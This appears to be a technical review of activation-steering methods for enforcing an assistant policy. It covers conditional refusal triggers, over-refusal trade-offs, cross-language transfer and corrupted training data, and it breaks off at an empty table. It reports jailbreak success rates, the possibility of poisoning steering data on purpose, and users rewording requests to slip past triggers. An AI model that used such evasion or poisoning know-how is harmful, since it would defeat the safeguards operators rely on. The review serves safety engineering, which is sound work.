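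Herbster and colleagues tested more directly whether steering lasts through a conversation. A steered copy of the model played an assistant with a malicious system prompt, and an unsteered copy played the user. In 20 conversations of five turns, the user asked about a different part of a concealed mistake each time. In 40 conversations of ten turns, a distressed user sought support from an assistant prompted to be dismissive. A fixed vector and both selective methods restored honesty and compassion throughout.

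The fixed vector caused the most repetition in both experiments, and the reflecting method caused the least. In the honesty conversations, replies produced with the reflecting method were about as repetitive as those of an unsteered model with an honest prompt. With the fixed vector, compassionate replies also became less coherent over the ten turns.

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) describes a harder test, which used the smaller Qwen3-8B and covered five concepts over 20 turns. After the first turn, the user sent only follow-ups that would fit any subject, so none asked for the concept again. *DIAL* (2026) describes a trained steering method and a ten-turn test of it.

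| Method and study | Measure | Early in the conversation | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed mean-difference vector, *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces* | Replies that are fluent and show the concept | 36% | 10% |
| Linear-AcT, an alternative steering method, same study | Same | 52% | 37% |
| System prompt, same study | Same | 91% | 71% |
| Trained steering, *DIAL* | Concept score (0.16 without steering) | 1.13 | 0.69 |

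The fixed vector failed mainly because the model got stuck in loops of repeated text. The study's own method, which uses a subspace instead of a single direction, was outperforming the system prompt by turn 20. In *DIAL*, the effect faded but remained well above the unsteered level. The researchers had trained their method only on single replies, and they report that training on longer contexts reduces the fading.

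One possible cause of the loops is that each steered reply becomes part of the prompt for the next. In Bigelow and colleagues' equation, examples in the prompt add to the log-odds, and steering adds a constant amount. A strength that is right for the first reply may therefore be too high for the tenth, when the nine earlier replies already shift the log-odds in the same direction. This would also explain why the selective methods do better, because they stop steering once an activation is past the boundary. But the same mechanism could work against the bank, because if the assistant gives advice once, that reply becomes an example for the rest of the conversation.

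The results probably differ because the tests do. Herbster and colleagues used a model nearly nine times as large, and their simulated users kept returning to the trait being measured, as a customer might keep asking for advice, while the follow-ups in the 20-turn test were more like those of a customer who has moved on. All these tests measured concepts and traits, not refusal, which Herbster and colleagues name as future work. They are good evidence that an effect can last for about ten turns, and that a setting chosen on single replies may not suit a long conversation.

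### Vectors made in English and used in other languages

Some results suggest that an engineer could make one vector from English training examples and use it in other languages. Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026) made vectors for five kinds of figurative language, such as metaphor and simile, in six languages and four models. A vector made in one language also steered the model in others.

A study by Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and others, published in *Science* in February 2026, covered many more concepts. According to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*, they steered models towards 512 concepts in five classes, including fears, moods and locations, and the method worked in languages such as Chinese and Hindi as well as English. The article gives no figures for any loss of effectiveness between languages. An earlier preprint by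 the same researchers, *Aggregate and conquer*, describes the method. For each layer, they train a non-linear predictor of the concept and find the direction in the activations that most affects the prediction. They then add these directions at every layer.

The evidence on refusal across languages is mixed. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) cites one study that found roughly parallel refusal directions in 14 languages and another that found only a weak trace of the English refusal signal in four African languages.

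In their own experiment, they rebuilt the Assistant Axis in 31 languages, using Qwen3-32B and machine-translated prompts. The cosine similarity with the English axis ranged from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish. Axes from two independent runs in the same language had a similarity of 0.97 in English and 0.89 in Swahili, so random variation is unlikely to explain the range across languages. Similarity with the English axis tended to be higher for languages with a larger share of the pages in Common Crawl, a large public web archive. It averaged 0.85 for languages with more than 1% of the pages and 0.58 for those with less than 0.1%. Chinese was an exception, at 0.62 despite its large share.

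The English axis steered nearly as well as each language's own axis, even in languages where the directions differ so much. Yoo and colleagues translated 315 harmful requests into nine languages and combined them with a jailbreak that has the model play an unscrupulous character. Without steering, the model gave clear and useful help in 51% of cases. Strong steering towards the assistant end reduced this to 23%, with little difference between the English axis and each language's own. At a weaker setting, a language's own axis was better by 1.8 percentage points. Steering away from the assistant end, which an operator wouldn't want, raised the rate by 2.1 points more with the own-language axis.

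This fits Venkatesh and Kurapath's finding that quite different vectors can have nearly the same effect on behaviour. It also shows that cosine similarity is a poor guide to how much of the effect will survive. However, Yoo and colleagues scaled the steering strength to the typical size of activations in each language, so an operator who used the same α for every language might see worse results. Even at the best average, the model still gives harmful help in nearly a quarter of cases.

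Thresholds are more sensitive to language. Lu and colleagues set a minimum position from English data. Yoo and colleagues found that the model's normal state lay above this threshold in English but below it in all 30 other languages. Capping would therefore change ordinary replies in those languages, most strongly in the ones with little training data. Yoo and colleagues didn't measure the capped replies, so it is unclear whether customers would notice. The bank would be wise to set a separate threshold for each language.

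Vectors that represent a language itself transfer less well. In *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, the average score was 65.9 with a language's own vector, 63.6 with the vector of the nearest other language and 62.4 with random vectors. The nearest language's vector therefore kept only about a third of the advantage over random ones. In *Improving Multilingual Language Models by Aligning Representations through Steering*, transfer also weakened as the representations of two languages grew further apart.

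### Flawed training data

A vector may also fail in new settings because the examples used to make it were wrong. *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (2026) tests this by damaging a growing share of the training data. Each dataset had 800 pairs for making the vector and 200 for testing it. The researchers replaced pairs with random characters, swapped the wanted and unwanted answers, or inserted pairs that steer towards a different behaviour.

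The formula for the mean difference shows why these flaws have different consequences. If a share ε of typical pairs has its answers swapped, those pairs contribute −v instead of v, and the average becomes

(1 − ε)v − εv = (1 − 2ε)v

Swapping 10% of the labels leaves the vector's direction unchanged and reduces its length to 80% of the original, so a slightly higher α can compensate. The length falls to 40% of the original when 30% of the labels are swapped, and to zero when half are.

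Pairs for another behaviour also change the direction. If 20% of the pairs belong to a behaviour with vector (0, 3), and v = (2, −1), the average is 0.8 × (2, −1) + 0.2 × (0, 3) = (1.6, −0.2). Raising α would then strengthen both behaviours. This is the more worrying kind of corruption for an operator who buys or downloads training data, since somebody could insert such pairs on purpose.

To fix this, the study replaces the ordinary average with a robust estimator, a formula designed to limit the influence of outliers. When up to 30% of the data contained random characters, the vector performed as well as one made from the clean pairs alone. But random characters are unusually easy to tell from real examples. Systematic labelling errors may be harder to remove, because the mislabelled pairs form a consistent group and may not look like outliers.

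### Larger and newer models

Most steering experiments use fairly small models, so it matters whether the effect grows or shrinks with size. The evidence is mixed. According to the *Science* study, as quoted by UC San Diego, "newer and larger LLMs were more steerable". *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a 2026 forum post, argues the opposite.

The author argues that steering is usable only within a range of strengths. If it is too weak, the model ignores it or recovers, and if it is too strong, the text falls apart. The author expects better models to recover more easily, which would narrow the range and eventually close it. To test this, the author tried to make Gemma 3 models of several sizes give a wrong answer to "What type of bird is a caracara?" (a falcon). The steering vector was the difference between the activations for "owl" and "hawk" in one sentence, and the author measured capability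 with five simple programming questions.

Smaller models answered "owl" at steering strengths that left most of their programming ability intact. The largest models couldn't be steered this way because they became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. The same trend appeared across the three smaller models on two more questions, about a capital city and a planet.

The two results are compatible because the studies steered models towards different things. The *Science* study used moods, fears and places, which a reply can express in many ways. The forum experiment tried to make models state a particular falsehood that contradicted a fact they had learned. Its author thinks this is unusually hard and suspects that larger models store facts more redundantly, across more layers. The methods also differ. The *Science* researchers used up to 500 training examples per concept, whereas the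 forum author used a single pair of words for the first question. One commenter recommended steering more layers. Another reported no clear limit up to 12 billion parameters with a different method that works on the model's weights.

The forum experiment is small, and its author presents it as a warning sign rather than a demonstration. Two other findings give the warning some support. McKenzie and colleagues found that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 recovered from irrelevant steering more often than smaller models did. On the same model, Herbster and colleagues found that a fixed vector worked well at its best setting but much worse after small changes of layer or strength. Their selective methods worked over a wider range of settings, so sensitivity to these settings depends on the method as well as the model.

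The *Science* result is the more relevant one for the bank, because declining to give investment advice is more like adopting a manner than asserting a falsehood. But it measures how readily models take on a concept, not how often they then break a rule.

When the bank changes models, it also needs a new vector, because activations in one model don't correspond to those in another. *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* (2025) adapted existing vectors using a linear formula that converts one model's activations into another's. Vectors from smaller models could then steer larger ones across eleven concepts, including harmlessness and honesty. The study gives no automatic way to choose the settings for the new model, so the bank would still have to find the right strength by testing.

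## Turning a written rule into a condition and a response

Conditional steering adds a test of which inputs the policy covers, which a steering vector alone lacks. With this test, an operator can set up something close to a rule, such as "if the customer asks for investment advice, decline". Lee and colleagues named their version Conditional Activation Steering (CAST), and researchers have compared several later methods with it.

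### How CAST decides when to steer

CAST has two vectors. The behaviour vector v is an ordinary steering vector, here for refusal. The condition vector c represents a kind of input, such as harmful requests. The software computes a score s from an activation h and then adds the behaviour vector or leaves it out:

h' = h + f(s)·αv, where s = sim(h, proj_c h)

Here proj_c h is the part of h that lies along c, and sim is cosine similarity. The function f is 1 if s exceeds a threshold θ and 0 otherwise. In practice, the software computes s at one early layer and adds v at several later ones.

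Suppose c = (1, 0) and θ = 0.5. For h = (3, 4), the part along c is (3, 0), so s = (3×3 + 4×0)/(5×3) = 0.6 and steering starts. For h = (1, 4), s is only 0.24, so steering stays off. For h = (−3, 4), s is also 0.6, because s doesn't depend on whether the part along c points the same way as c or the opposite way.

The software runs this test once, on the prompt. If the condition holds, it adds the behaviour vector for every token of the reply. If not, it leaves the whole reply unsteered. The bank's assistant could therefore receive a harmless question about fees and recommend a fund in the third paragraph of its reply without triggering CAST.

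To make the refusal vector, Lee and colleagues combined 100 everyday instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset, with 100 refusing and complying openings ("Sorry I can't", "Sure! Let me"), which gave 10,000 contrasting pairs. For a condition vector, they used prompts that meet the condition and prompts that don't, and averaged the activations over all the tokens of each prompt. Each vector is the first principal component of the centred data, the direction along which the examples vary most. This method gives a good condition vector only if the prompts differ most in the way the operator cares about.

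A program then searches for a layer, a threshold and whether to steer above or below that threshold, since the prompts covered by the rule score higher than other prompts at some layers and lower at others. It tries combinations in the first half of the layers and keeps the one with the best F1 score on the training prompts. For Hermes 2 Pro, an 8-billion-parameter model, the selected condition was a score below 0.048 at layer 7. For another model, Zephyr, the useful thresholds for harmfulness were between 0.4 and 0.6. An engineer still chooses the layers and strength of the behaviour vector by hand. Most of the experiments take less than an hour to repeat, but Lee and colleagues warn that the method is highly sensitive to these settings.

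### Refusal rates with and without the condition

For the main experiment, a language model wrote 4,050 harmful prompts, 90 in each of 45 categories, and the researchers paired each prompt with a harmless Alpaca instruction. They tested seven models on 450 harmful prompts from Sorry-Bench, a benchmark of requests that a model should refuse, and on 500 other Alpaca instructions. The table shows the percentage of prompts refused without steering, with the refusal vector always on, and with CAST.

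| Model | Harmful: none | Harmful: always on | Harmful: CAST | Harmless: none | Harmless: always on | Harmless: CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8 | 100.0 | 90.7 | 0.0 | 96.4 | 2.2 |
| Danube 3 4B | 46.2 | 77.1 | 69.8 | 0.6 | 46.0 | 1.8 |
| OLMo 7B | 53.1 | 93.3 | 86.2 | 5.2 | 89.6 | 6.0 |
| Zephyr 7B | 35.8 | 99.3 | 88.2 | 0.2 | 94.8 | 6.8 |
| Hermes 2 Pro 8B | 19.3 | 98.0 | 83.3 | 1.0 | 91.8 | 2.4 |
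| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7 | 84.4 | 86.7 | 3.0 | 80.6 | 3.2 |
| NeuralDaredevil 8B | 25.8 | 99.1 | 83.3 | 2.4 | 98.6 | 3.0 |

Adding the condition makes a nearly useless intervention fairly good. With the vector always on, most of the models refused almost everything. With CAST, Hermes had refusal rates close to those of the safety-trained 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, which refused 88.4% of the harmful prompts and 3.0% of the harmless ones.

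Three features of the test probably make these results look better than they should. The 4,050 training prompts are new versions of Sorry-Bench prompts, and their number is consistent with nine versions of each of the 450 test prompts, so the results are weak evidence about unfamiliar kinds of harmful requests. The harmless prompts, such as "How do you disperse water from a tree-watering device?", are also easy to tell apart from the harmful ones. None of them has to resemble a harmful request in the way that "What is an index fund?" resembles a request for financial advice. Finally, the automatic judge counted a reply as a refusal if a classifier labeled it as one or if it contained any word from a list that included "harm", "illegal" and "consequences". A reply that answered a harmful question and added that the activity is illegal would have counted as a refusal.

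The refusal rates combine the errors of the trigger with those of the behaviour vector, but a rough calculation can separate them. Suppose the condition holds for a share t of the harmful prompts, and the model refuses the rest as often as it would without steering. For Hermes,

83.3 = 98.0t + 19.3(1 − t), which gives t ≈ 0.81

The same calculation gives between 76% and 83% for five of the other models. It fails for the larger Qwen, which refused slightly more with CAST than with the vector always on. The calculation assumes that the trigger catches harmful prompts at the same rate whether or not the model already refuses them. If that is roughly right, these triggers missed about one harmful prompt in five, on test prompts closely related to their training data.

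### Misses and failed refusals at the bank

Assume that the bank does much better. Its trigger catches 95% of the requests that the rule covers, and the steered assistant refuses 97% of those. The share refused is

0.95 × 0.97 = 0.9215, or 92.15%

If the assistant answers every request that the trigger misses, 78,500 of every million requests for advice get an answer. The trigger misses 50,000 of these, and the assistant answers the other 28,500 even though the trigger caught them. A perfect refusal vector would still leave the 50,000. To reduce the share answered to 0.3%, the upper bound that a test of 1,000 requests with no failures can establish, the bank would need the trigger to catch about 99.85% of requests and the assistant to refuse about 99.85% of those caught.

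Training may already make the assistant cautious. If it declines 73% of requests for advice without steering, it will answer about 13,500 of the 50,000 missed requests, and the total falls to 42,000. But a customer who searches for wordings that get past the trigger will also look for ones that the unsteered assistant answers.

The bank could reduce the misses by lowering the threshold. Suppose the scores of permitted questions about investing follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scores of covered requests follow one with mean 3 and the same standard deviation. Suppose also that the steered assistant refuses 97% of the messages the trigger catches, and the unsteered assistant answers everything.

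| Threshold | Covered requests caught | Requests for advice answered, per million | Permitted questions caught | Permitted questions refused, per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 84.1% | 183,900 | 2.3% | 22,100 |
| 1.355 | 95.0% | 78,500 | 8.8% | 85,100 |
| 1.0 | 97.7% | 52,100 | 15.9% | 153,900 |
| 0.5 | 99.4% | 36,000 | 30.9% | 299,300 |

Each step removes fewer violations than the last and adds more over-refusals. Even a trigger that fires on every message leaves 30,000 violations per million requests that should be refused, because the steered assistant still answers 3% of them. An operator could instead use the trigger to block the reply, which would prevent those 30,000 violations but not the ones on requests the trigger misses.

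CAST picks its threshold by F1 score, which doesn't account for how the bank weighs a violation against a refused customer. The threshold with the best F1 also depends on the mix of prompts. With equal numbers of covered and permitted questions, as in CAST's training data, it is about 1.5 in this example. If permitted questions are nine times as common as covered ones, it rises to about 2.1, where the trigger misses 18% of requests for advice. The bank would do better to decide the highest over-refusal rate it can tolerate and use the lowest threshold that stays within that limit. Lee and colleagues show that moving the threshold makes a model more or less likely to refuse, but they leave the choice of trade-off to later work.

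### Joining conditions with "or" and reversing them with "not"

An operator with more than one rule, such as a bank, can combine conditions in CAST. Lee and colleagues made condition vectors for sexual content, legal opinions, hate speech, crime planning and health consultations. They had GPT-4o rewrite ordinary Alpaca prompts to fit each category and used 700 of the rewritten prompts per category for training. For contrast, they used examples from the other four categories and the original prompts.

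An "or" rule adds the refusal vector if any of its conditions holds. In the experiments, such rules made models refuse prompts in the chosen categories and mostly continue to answer ordinary ones. With Llama 3.1, which already refused hate speech and crime planning, the researchers added refusals for legal and health questions. An operator can also remove refusals from a category by subtracting the refusal vector, though combining removals with additions tended to weaken the new refusals.

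False alarms accumulate when rules are joined by "or". If each of ten rules wrongly catches 2% of permitted messages, independently of the others, together they catch 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. An operator who tests each rule separately would find each result acceptable and miss the combined rate.

Reversing the comparison gives a "not" rule, such as refusing everything that isn't a health question. The model then refuses unfamiliar inputs by default. Lee and colleagues tested such rules on four categories for which they had made no vector: gambling, financial advice, privacy violations and malware. The restriction extended to all four, with varying success. For most categories, it worked better than a prompt telling the model to stay within the subject. This is a promising way for the bank to keep an assistant off topics such as medicine and politics.

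It is less promising for the rule on advice. A "not" rule worked better for hate speech than for legal opinions, and in general it increased refusal of other subjects more when they were further in meaning from the permitted category, as measured by a separate language model. Requests for investment advice and permitted questions about investments are very close in meaning. More training examples may not help much either, because performance levelled off quickly as the researchers added them.

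### Triggers on subjects missing from their training data

CAST's training data uses Alpaca prompts as its "harmless" examples, but these don't cover everything a customer might ask. Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ALTSTEER*, tested CAST on mathematics. They ran its search on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which gave layer 13 and a threshold of 0.25. With these settings, many problems triggered the refusal vector, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 74.6% to 0.4%. On Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy fell from 82.9% to 1.1%.

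These numbers come from a competing method's evaluation, and including some mathematics among the harmless prompts during the search might well have prevented the collapse. In another comparison of methods, this time for reducing toxic text, CAST lowered scores on a broad knowledge test by less than two percentage points. But the researchers chose each method's settings so that the score could fall by at most 3%, which ruled out a collapse. Settings that best separate two training sets can be disastrous on a third kind of input, so an operator has to test for that.

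Kwon and colleagues found the opposite weakness in Latent Guard, a method that compares each prompt with typical harmful and harmless examples. It let many adversarial prompts through. Their own trigger compares the activation at the last token of the prompt with a refusal vector at every layer, and averages the cosines:

s = (1/L) Σ cos(h_l, v_l)

where L is the number of layers. Steering starts if s is positive. The refusal vector contrasts harmful prompts that the model refuses with harmful prompts that it answers, so the score estimates how inclined the model already is to refuse.

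This trigger barely changed either model's accuracy on GSM8K math problems. When it fired, the prompt was harmful 96% of the time on Llama and 99% on Qwen, but it caught only 77% and 81% of the harmful prompts. Using just the last layer would have caught 89% and 85% but raised more false alarms. Kwon and colleagues preferred the trigger with fewer false alarms because most requests to a deployed system are harmless.

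A more basic problem for a written policy is that this trigger depends on the model's existing tendency to refuse. An ordinary chatbot would rarely refuse a question about savings, so the trigger would probably stay off for most requests the bank wants to stop. The results on harmful prompts fit this explanation, since the method barely changed Llama's refusal rate on any of the four benchmarks. On AdvBench, for example, the rate was 93.5% before and 92.3% after.

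### Strengths that depend on the input

CAST applies the full vector or none. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (DSAS), replace this switch with a scale. At each steered layer, a small classifier gives every token a value g between 0 and 1, which estimates how much its activation resembles the unwanted examples. The new activation is

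h' = (1 − g)h + g·T(h)

where T is any steering method. If T adds αv, this simplifies to h' = h + gαv. With α = 4, a token with g = 0.9 gets a strength of 3.6 and one with g = 0.05 gets 0.2.

The classifier needs very little data. In the toxicity experiments, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues used 32 toxic sentences and 32 control sentences, with another 32 as the target for steering. Because the classifier also runs on the tokens the model generates, DSAS can react to a recommendation that begins halfway through an answer. The table gives toxicity scores in percent for three small models, with settings that limited the loss in general language ability.

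| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| Fixed mean-difference vector | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| CAST | 11.5 | 14.1 | 11.1 |
| AlphaSteer | 11.4 | 6.9 | 16.3 |
| Mean-difference vector with DSAS | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |

Selective strength therefore allows more steering for the same damage to other text. The control set is also a natural place to put a policy's exceptions. In a demonstration where bananas were the forbidden subject, each control sentence had the same structure as a forbidden one. For example, "The scientific name for the domestic cat is Felis catus" was paired with the equivalent sentence about bananas. The bank could likewise pair requests for advice with explanations of funds.

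The demonstration's target sentences were refusals, such as a statement that the content is against policy. In the published examples, the model stopped writing about bananas, but instead of refusing, it continued with cheese, apples and pears, or with text about computer files. An operator whose policy only forbids content could accept some of these outputs, but the bank's policy also prescribes what the assistant should say.

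AlphaSteer starts from the permitted inputs instead. *ALTSTEER* and the DSAS paper describe it as learning an input-dependent transformation under a null-space constraint. A transformation's null space is the set of activations it turns into zero, so the aim is to put benign activations there and add nothing to them. If all benign activations were multiples of (1, 0), a correction based only on the second number would leave them unchanged and still act on a harmful activation such as (1, 2). This protects permitted questions only to the extent that the benign examples represent what customers ask. A permitted question with an activation of (1, 0.5) would receive a quarter of the harmful one's correction.

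This flexibility needs data because the number of learned values grows with the square of the activation's length, reaching about 26 million for a length of 5,120. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues argue that this makes AlphaSteer prone to overfitting when examples are few. DSAS is designed for that situation, so the table may understate what AlphaSteer can do with more examples.

Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, learn the strength itself. They keep the steering vector d fixed and add a "sensing vector" c:

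h' = h + (c·h + b)d

The term in brackets is the steering strength, which can take any value, including negative ones. Training adjusts c and the constant b at every layer to make the steered model more likely to write a set of example answers. With ten examples per task, average accuracy across 11 tasks rose from 65% with the best fixed strength to 87% on Qwen2.5-7B, and from 74% to 88% on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

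The gains came mostly from tasks such as step-by-step mathematics and translation. On safety refusals, the learned strength scored 94.5% and the fixed one 95.0%, with 50 test prompts for each model. When a fixed vector already makes a model refuse nearly everything it should, a better strength can't improve the results much. A learned strength may be more useful when a message mixes permitted and forbidden parts. For example, if a customer asks what an index fund is and whether to buy one, the model should explain the term and then politely decline to say whether to buy. In one demonstration, the method steered parts of a structured answer differently, pushing two fields towards opposite sentiments and leaving a third unchanged.

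Hsu and colleagues also tested DSAS and found it about as good as a fixed strength, sometimes slightly worse. This seems to contradict the results above, probably because the two studies measured different things. In the 11 tasks, the model should show the steered behaviour on every test prompt, so a method gains nothing by steering less. DSAS is meant to steer less on text that doesn't need it, and doing so improves a method's score in DSAS's own tests.

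### Responses other than a refusal

Many policies require more than a refusal. In *SAFESTEER*, Ghosh, Ziser and colleagues (2025) make a separate vector for each category of harm and steer the model towards safe text on the same subject, without an explicit refusal. Their example is a character in a crime-themed game who has to talk about crime within certain limits.

On one set of harmful questions, the share of Llama-3-8B's responses that were unsafe fell from 80–92.5% to zero in all three categories tested. These are the best results from several settings. The percentages are all multiples of 2.5, which would fit a test of 40 questions per category, and zero unsafe responses in 40 is still compatible with a true rate of about 7%. Coherence fell by about a third or more in this test. It held up better, and improved in one category, when the researchers made the vectors from general harmless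 text. With category-specific text, the older Llama-2-7B still gave unsafe responses more than half the time.

The method assumes that the operator already knows which category a request belongs to, so the bank would first need a trigger to identify the category. Any requests the trigger missed would still count as errors.

*ALTSTEER* comes closest to the bank's "decline and offer an appointment". Besides the refusal vector, it uses one that contrasts explained refusals, which give a reason and a safe alternative, with bare ones. Kwon and colleagues remove the part of this second vector that points along the refusal vector, and then change the two strengths as the answer grows:

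refusal strength = r₀(1 − √(i/T)), alternative strength = a₀(1 + √(i/T))

Here i is the token's position and T is the maximum length, 512. On Llama, r₀ was 1.5 and a₀ was 1.0. The refusal strength falls to 0.75 by token 128 and to 0 by the end, while the alternative strength rises to 1.5 and then to 2, so the answer begins as a refusal and then becomes constructive.

Across four sets of harmful prompts, the share of Llama's responses that offered an alternative rose from 24.5% to 74.6%, but the share of those responses that were unsafe also rose, from 8.6% to 18.0%. Together, these figures mean that unsafe responses offering an alternative rose from about 2% of all responses to about 13%. Qwen2.5 already offered alternatives in nine cases out of ten and changed little. An alternative can itself break the rule. For example, an assistant that says "I can't advise you, but many people your age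 choose a balanced fund" follows the prescribed form but still gives advice. A policy that requires an alternative therefore needs a test of what the alternative contains.

### Whether the model follows the rule or its topic

Lee and colleagues' training examples for "legal opinion" include "Write three aspects of copyright law" and "Create a summary of the laws governing intellectual property", and one for "health consultation" is about factors that affect digestion. These are requests for information about a subject. A model steered on such a condition would refuse to summarise a law, which a rule against legal opinions normally allows. The experiments show that CAST can recognise a topic, but they don't test whether it can recognise the act of giving an opinion.

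Better examples might teach the difference, but a model can also reach the right verdict by a shortcut. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verdict Without the Rule*, looked for such shortcuts in compliance judgments. They gave five models a rule and a description of a case and asked whether the case complied. The cases came from 20 areas, including data protection, money laundering and the policies of online platforms. The researchers then kept the case the same but deleted the rule, replaced it with one from a different area, or reversed its obligations by changing "must" and "shall" to "must not" and "shall not". They measured sensitivity as the share of verdicts that changed.

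| Model | Rule deleted | Rule replaced | Obligations reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.1% | 9.5% | 8.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 7.9% | 6.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.2% | 11.8% | 13.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 7.6% | 10.3% | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 1.4% | 1.5% | 0.9% |

The four general-purpose models were right in 90% to 92% of cases with the original rule, and their accuracy stayed within four points of that without a rule. Llama Guard, which is built to classify unsafe content under its own fixed categories, labeled almost everything compliant and scored 51%. Sadhu and colleagues attribute this to the unfamiliar task.

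Low sensitivity doesn't prove that a model ignores the rule. If a case describes a company secretly selling medical records, the verdict is easy to guess without the rule. To allow for this, the researchers looked at cases that a model judged correctly with the rule and wrongly without it. In those cases, replacing the rule changed 73% to 78% of the general-purpose models' verdicts. They take this as evidence that models respond to the rule when it decides the outcome. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the cases were selected for verdicts that had already changed when the rule was added or removed. Given each model's general tendency towards one verdict or the other, 67% to 72% would have changed anyway, and only one of the four models clearly exceeded its expected rate.

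The type of case also matters. On two other datasets, the largest model's verdicts changed in 26% and 32% of tests. It was guessing on one, but it was right 79% of the time on the other, where it judged statements against contract excerpts. When the text and the rule are closely related, a model may have to use both.

Sadhu and colleagues made a similar measurement inside the models. They found a direction that separates compliant from non-compliant cases and checked how far an activation moved along it when the rule changed. On average, it moved by 13% to 23% of its usual distance from zero. Information about the rule may exist elsewhere in the activations, but an activation's position along this direction seems to depend mostly on the case. CAST's condition vectors are also directions that separate two sets of examples, so separating the examples well is weak evidence that they represent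 the rule.

### Why prompting and steering did not restore the rule's influence

The researchers next tried two ways to improve accuracy on the cases where no change to the rule had altered the verdict. First, they prompted the models to copy out the most relevant clause before deciding. No model improved significantly, and Qwen2.5's accuracy fell by 2.8 points. Second, they steered the two Llama models along the direction that separates compliant from non-compliant cases, at strengths from −1 to 1. The smaller model was most accurate without steering, at 92.8%. The larger one rose from 92.1% to 92.3%, which could easily be chance. Steering towards "non-compliant" tended to lower accuracy.

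A constant vector could hardly have done much here, because it pushes every verdict towards the same side whatever the applicable rule requires, correcting some errors and creating others. The models also had little room to improve, since they were already right in about 92% of these cases. The steering was also gentle, with a maximum strength of roughly a quarter of the activation's typical position along that direction.

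Sadhu and colleagues acknowledge a further limitation of the experiment, which is that their standard prompt contained only the first 300 characters of each rule. If the decisive clause came later, the model never received it, and no steering vector could have supplied it. The prompt that asked for a quotation included the full rule but also changed the instructions, so its effect is hard to interpret. The results are therefore evidence against only these two remedies.

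### Exceptions, definitions and updates

Exceptions are difficult for a trigger because permitted messages can closely resemble prohibited ones. Kwon and colleagues measured a similar problem on XSTest, a set of safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, where CAST lowered the share that Llama 3.1 answered from 93.6% to 87.6%. The bank could add a separate detector for permitted explanations and steer only if the message looks like a request for advice and doesn't look like an explanation. But the second detector makes mistakes too. If it wrongly exempts 10% of requests for advice, a trigger that caught 95% of them now leads to steering on only 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%. A customer could also try to get the exemption by wording the request as a general question.

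Some exceptions depend on facts outside the conversation. For example, suppose the bank is allowed to advise customers who have completed a risk assessment. The activations can't show whether a customer has completed one unless the software puts that fact in the prompt. It would be simpler and safer for ordinary code to check the customer's record and switch the rule on or off.

Definitions are a problem because the condition vector is built only from the examples, never from the words of the policy. Suppose the bank defines advice as a recommendation to a particular person, and all its examples of advice contain "my savings" while the permitted questions don't. The vector may then detect the word "my". It would catch "What are the fees on my account?" and miss "Would a 62-year-old with £40,000 be better off in shares?" Matched pairs like those in the banana demonstration should reduce this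 problem, if someone thinks of the right pairs. Ambiguous definitions are harder still, because the people who label the examples have to decide what the policy leaves open, and a single threshold then fixes their average judgment.

Adding or removing a whole category is easier than moving a boundary within one. An operator can add a category by joining its condition to the rule with "or", and remove one by deleting its condition. But if the regulator decides that comparing two named funds counts as advice, the bank can change one sentence of its policy without changing the condition vector. An engineer then has to relabel the affected examples, recompute the vector, search again for a layer and threshold, and test the result. The computation may take an hour, but the labeling and testing will take longer, since the old test results apply to the old rule.

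A safeguard that reads the written policy each time needs no new vector, but the verdicts that stayed the same after an obligation was reversed show that changing the text may not change the decision. Sadhu and colleagues suggest running their comparison as a check before deployment, because it needs few resources and no correct answers. To test an update more precisely, the bank can write pairs of requests in which the new rule changes how the assistant should handle only the first, such as a request to compare two named funds and a request to explain how funds differ in general. It can then count how often the assistant's behaviour changes on the first and stays the same on the second.

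## What steering one behaviour does to compliance with other rules

Paired requests like these test one rule at a time, but a policy usually has many. The bank's assistant must also keep account details private and refuse to help with fraud. All these behaviours depend on the same activations, so a vector added for one rule can change compliance with the others. Wolf and colleagues' theorem describes how steering worsens answers to unrelated questions, but it doesn't cover compliance with other rules.

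### Three tests of specificity

Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, call steering specific if it changes only the intended behaviour. They test three kinds of specificity. General specificity means that the model stays fluent and keeps its knowledge and mathematical ability. Control specificity means that steering leaves closely related behaviours unchanged. Robust specificity means that steering still leaves those behaviours unchanged when the inputs change, for example in an attack. Of the 12 earlier methods and benchmarks they reviewed, two at least partly tested related behaviours, and none tested robust specificity.

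The main task was reducing over-refusal. A bank might want this if its assistant refused to say what an index fund is. The related behaviour is refusing harmful requests, and the robustness test adds a jailbreak to the start of those requests.

They compared five methods on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters:

- the mean difference
- the weights of a linear probe
- a vector trained to make the wanted answers more likely
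- a combination of the probe and the trained vector
- partial orthogonalisation, which makes one vector for mistaken refusals and one for justified refusals, subtracts their overlap from the first, and removes the resulting direction from the activations

Partial orthogonalisation protects justified refusals by design. To give the other four methods similar protection, Goyal and Daumé added refusals of harmful requests to their examples of wanted behaviour.

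The table shows percentages without and with steering. The safety scores come from the classifier Llama Guard 2. The first three columns of results are for the mean difference and the last is for partial orthogonalisation.

| Model | Borderline but harmless requests answered | Safety on harmful requests | Safety with a jailbreak | Safety with a jailbreak, partial orthogonalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
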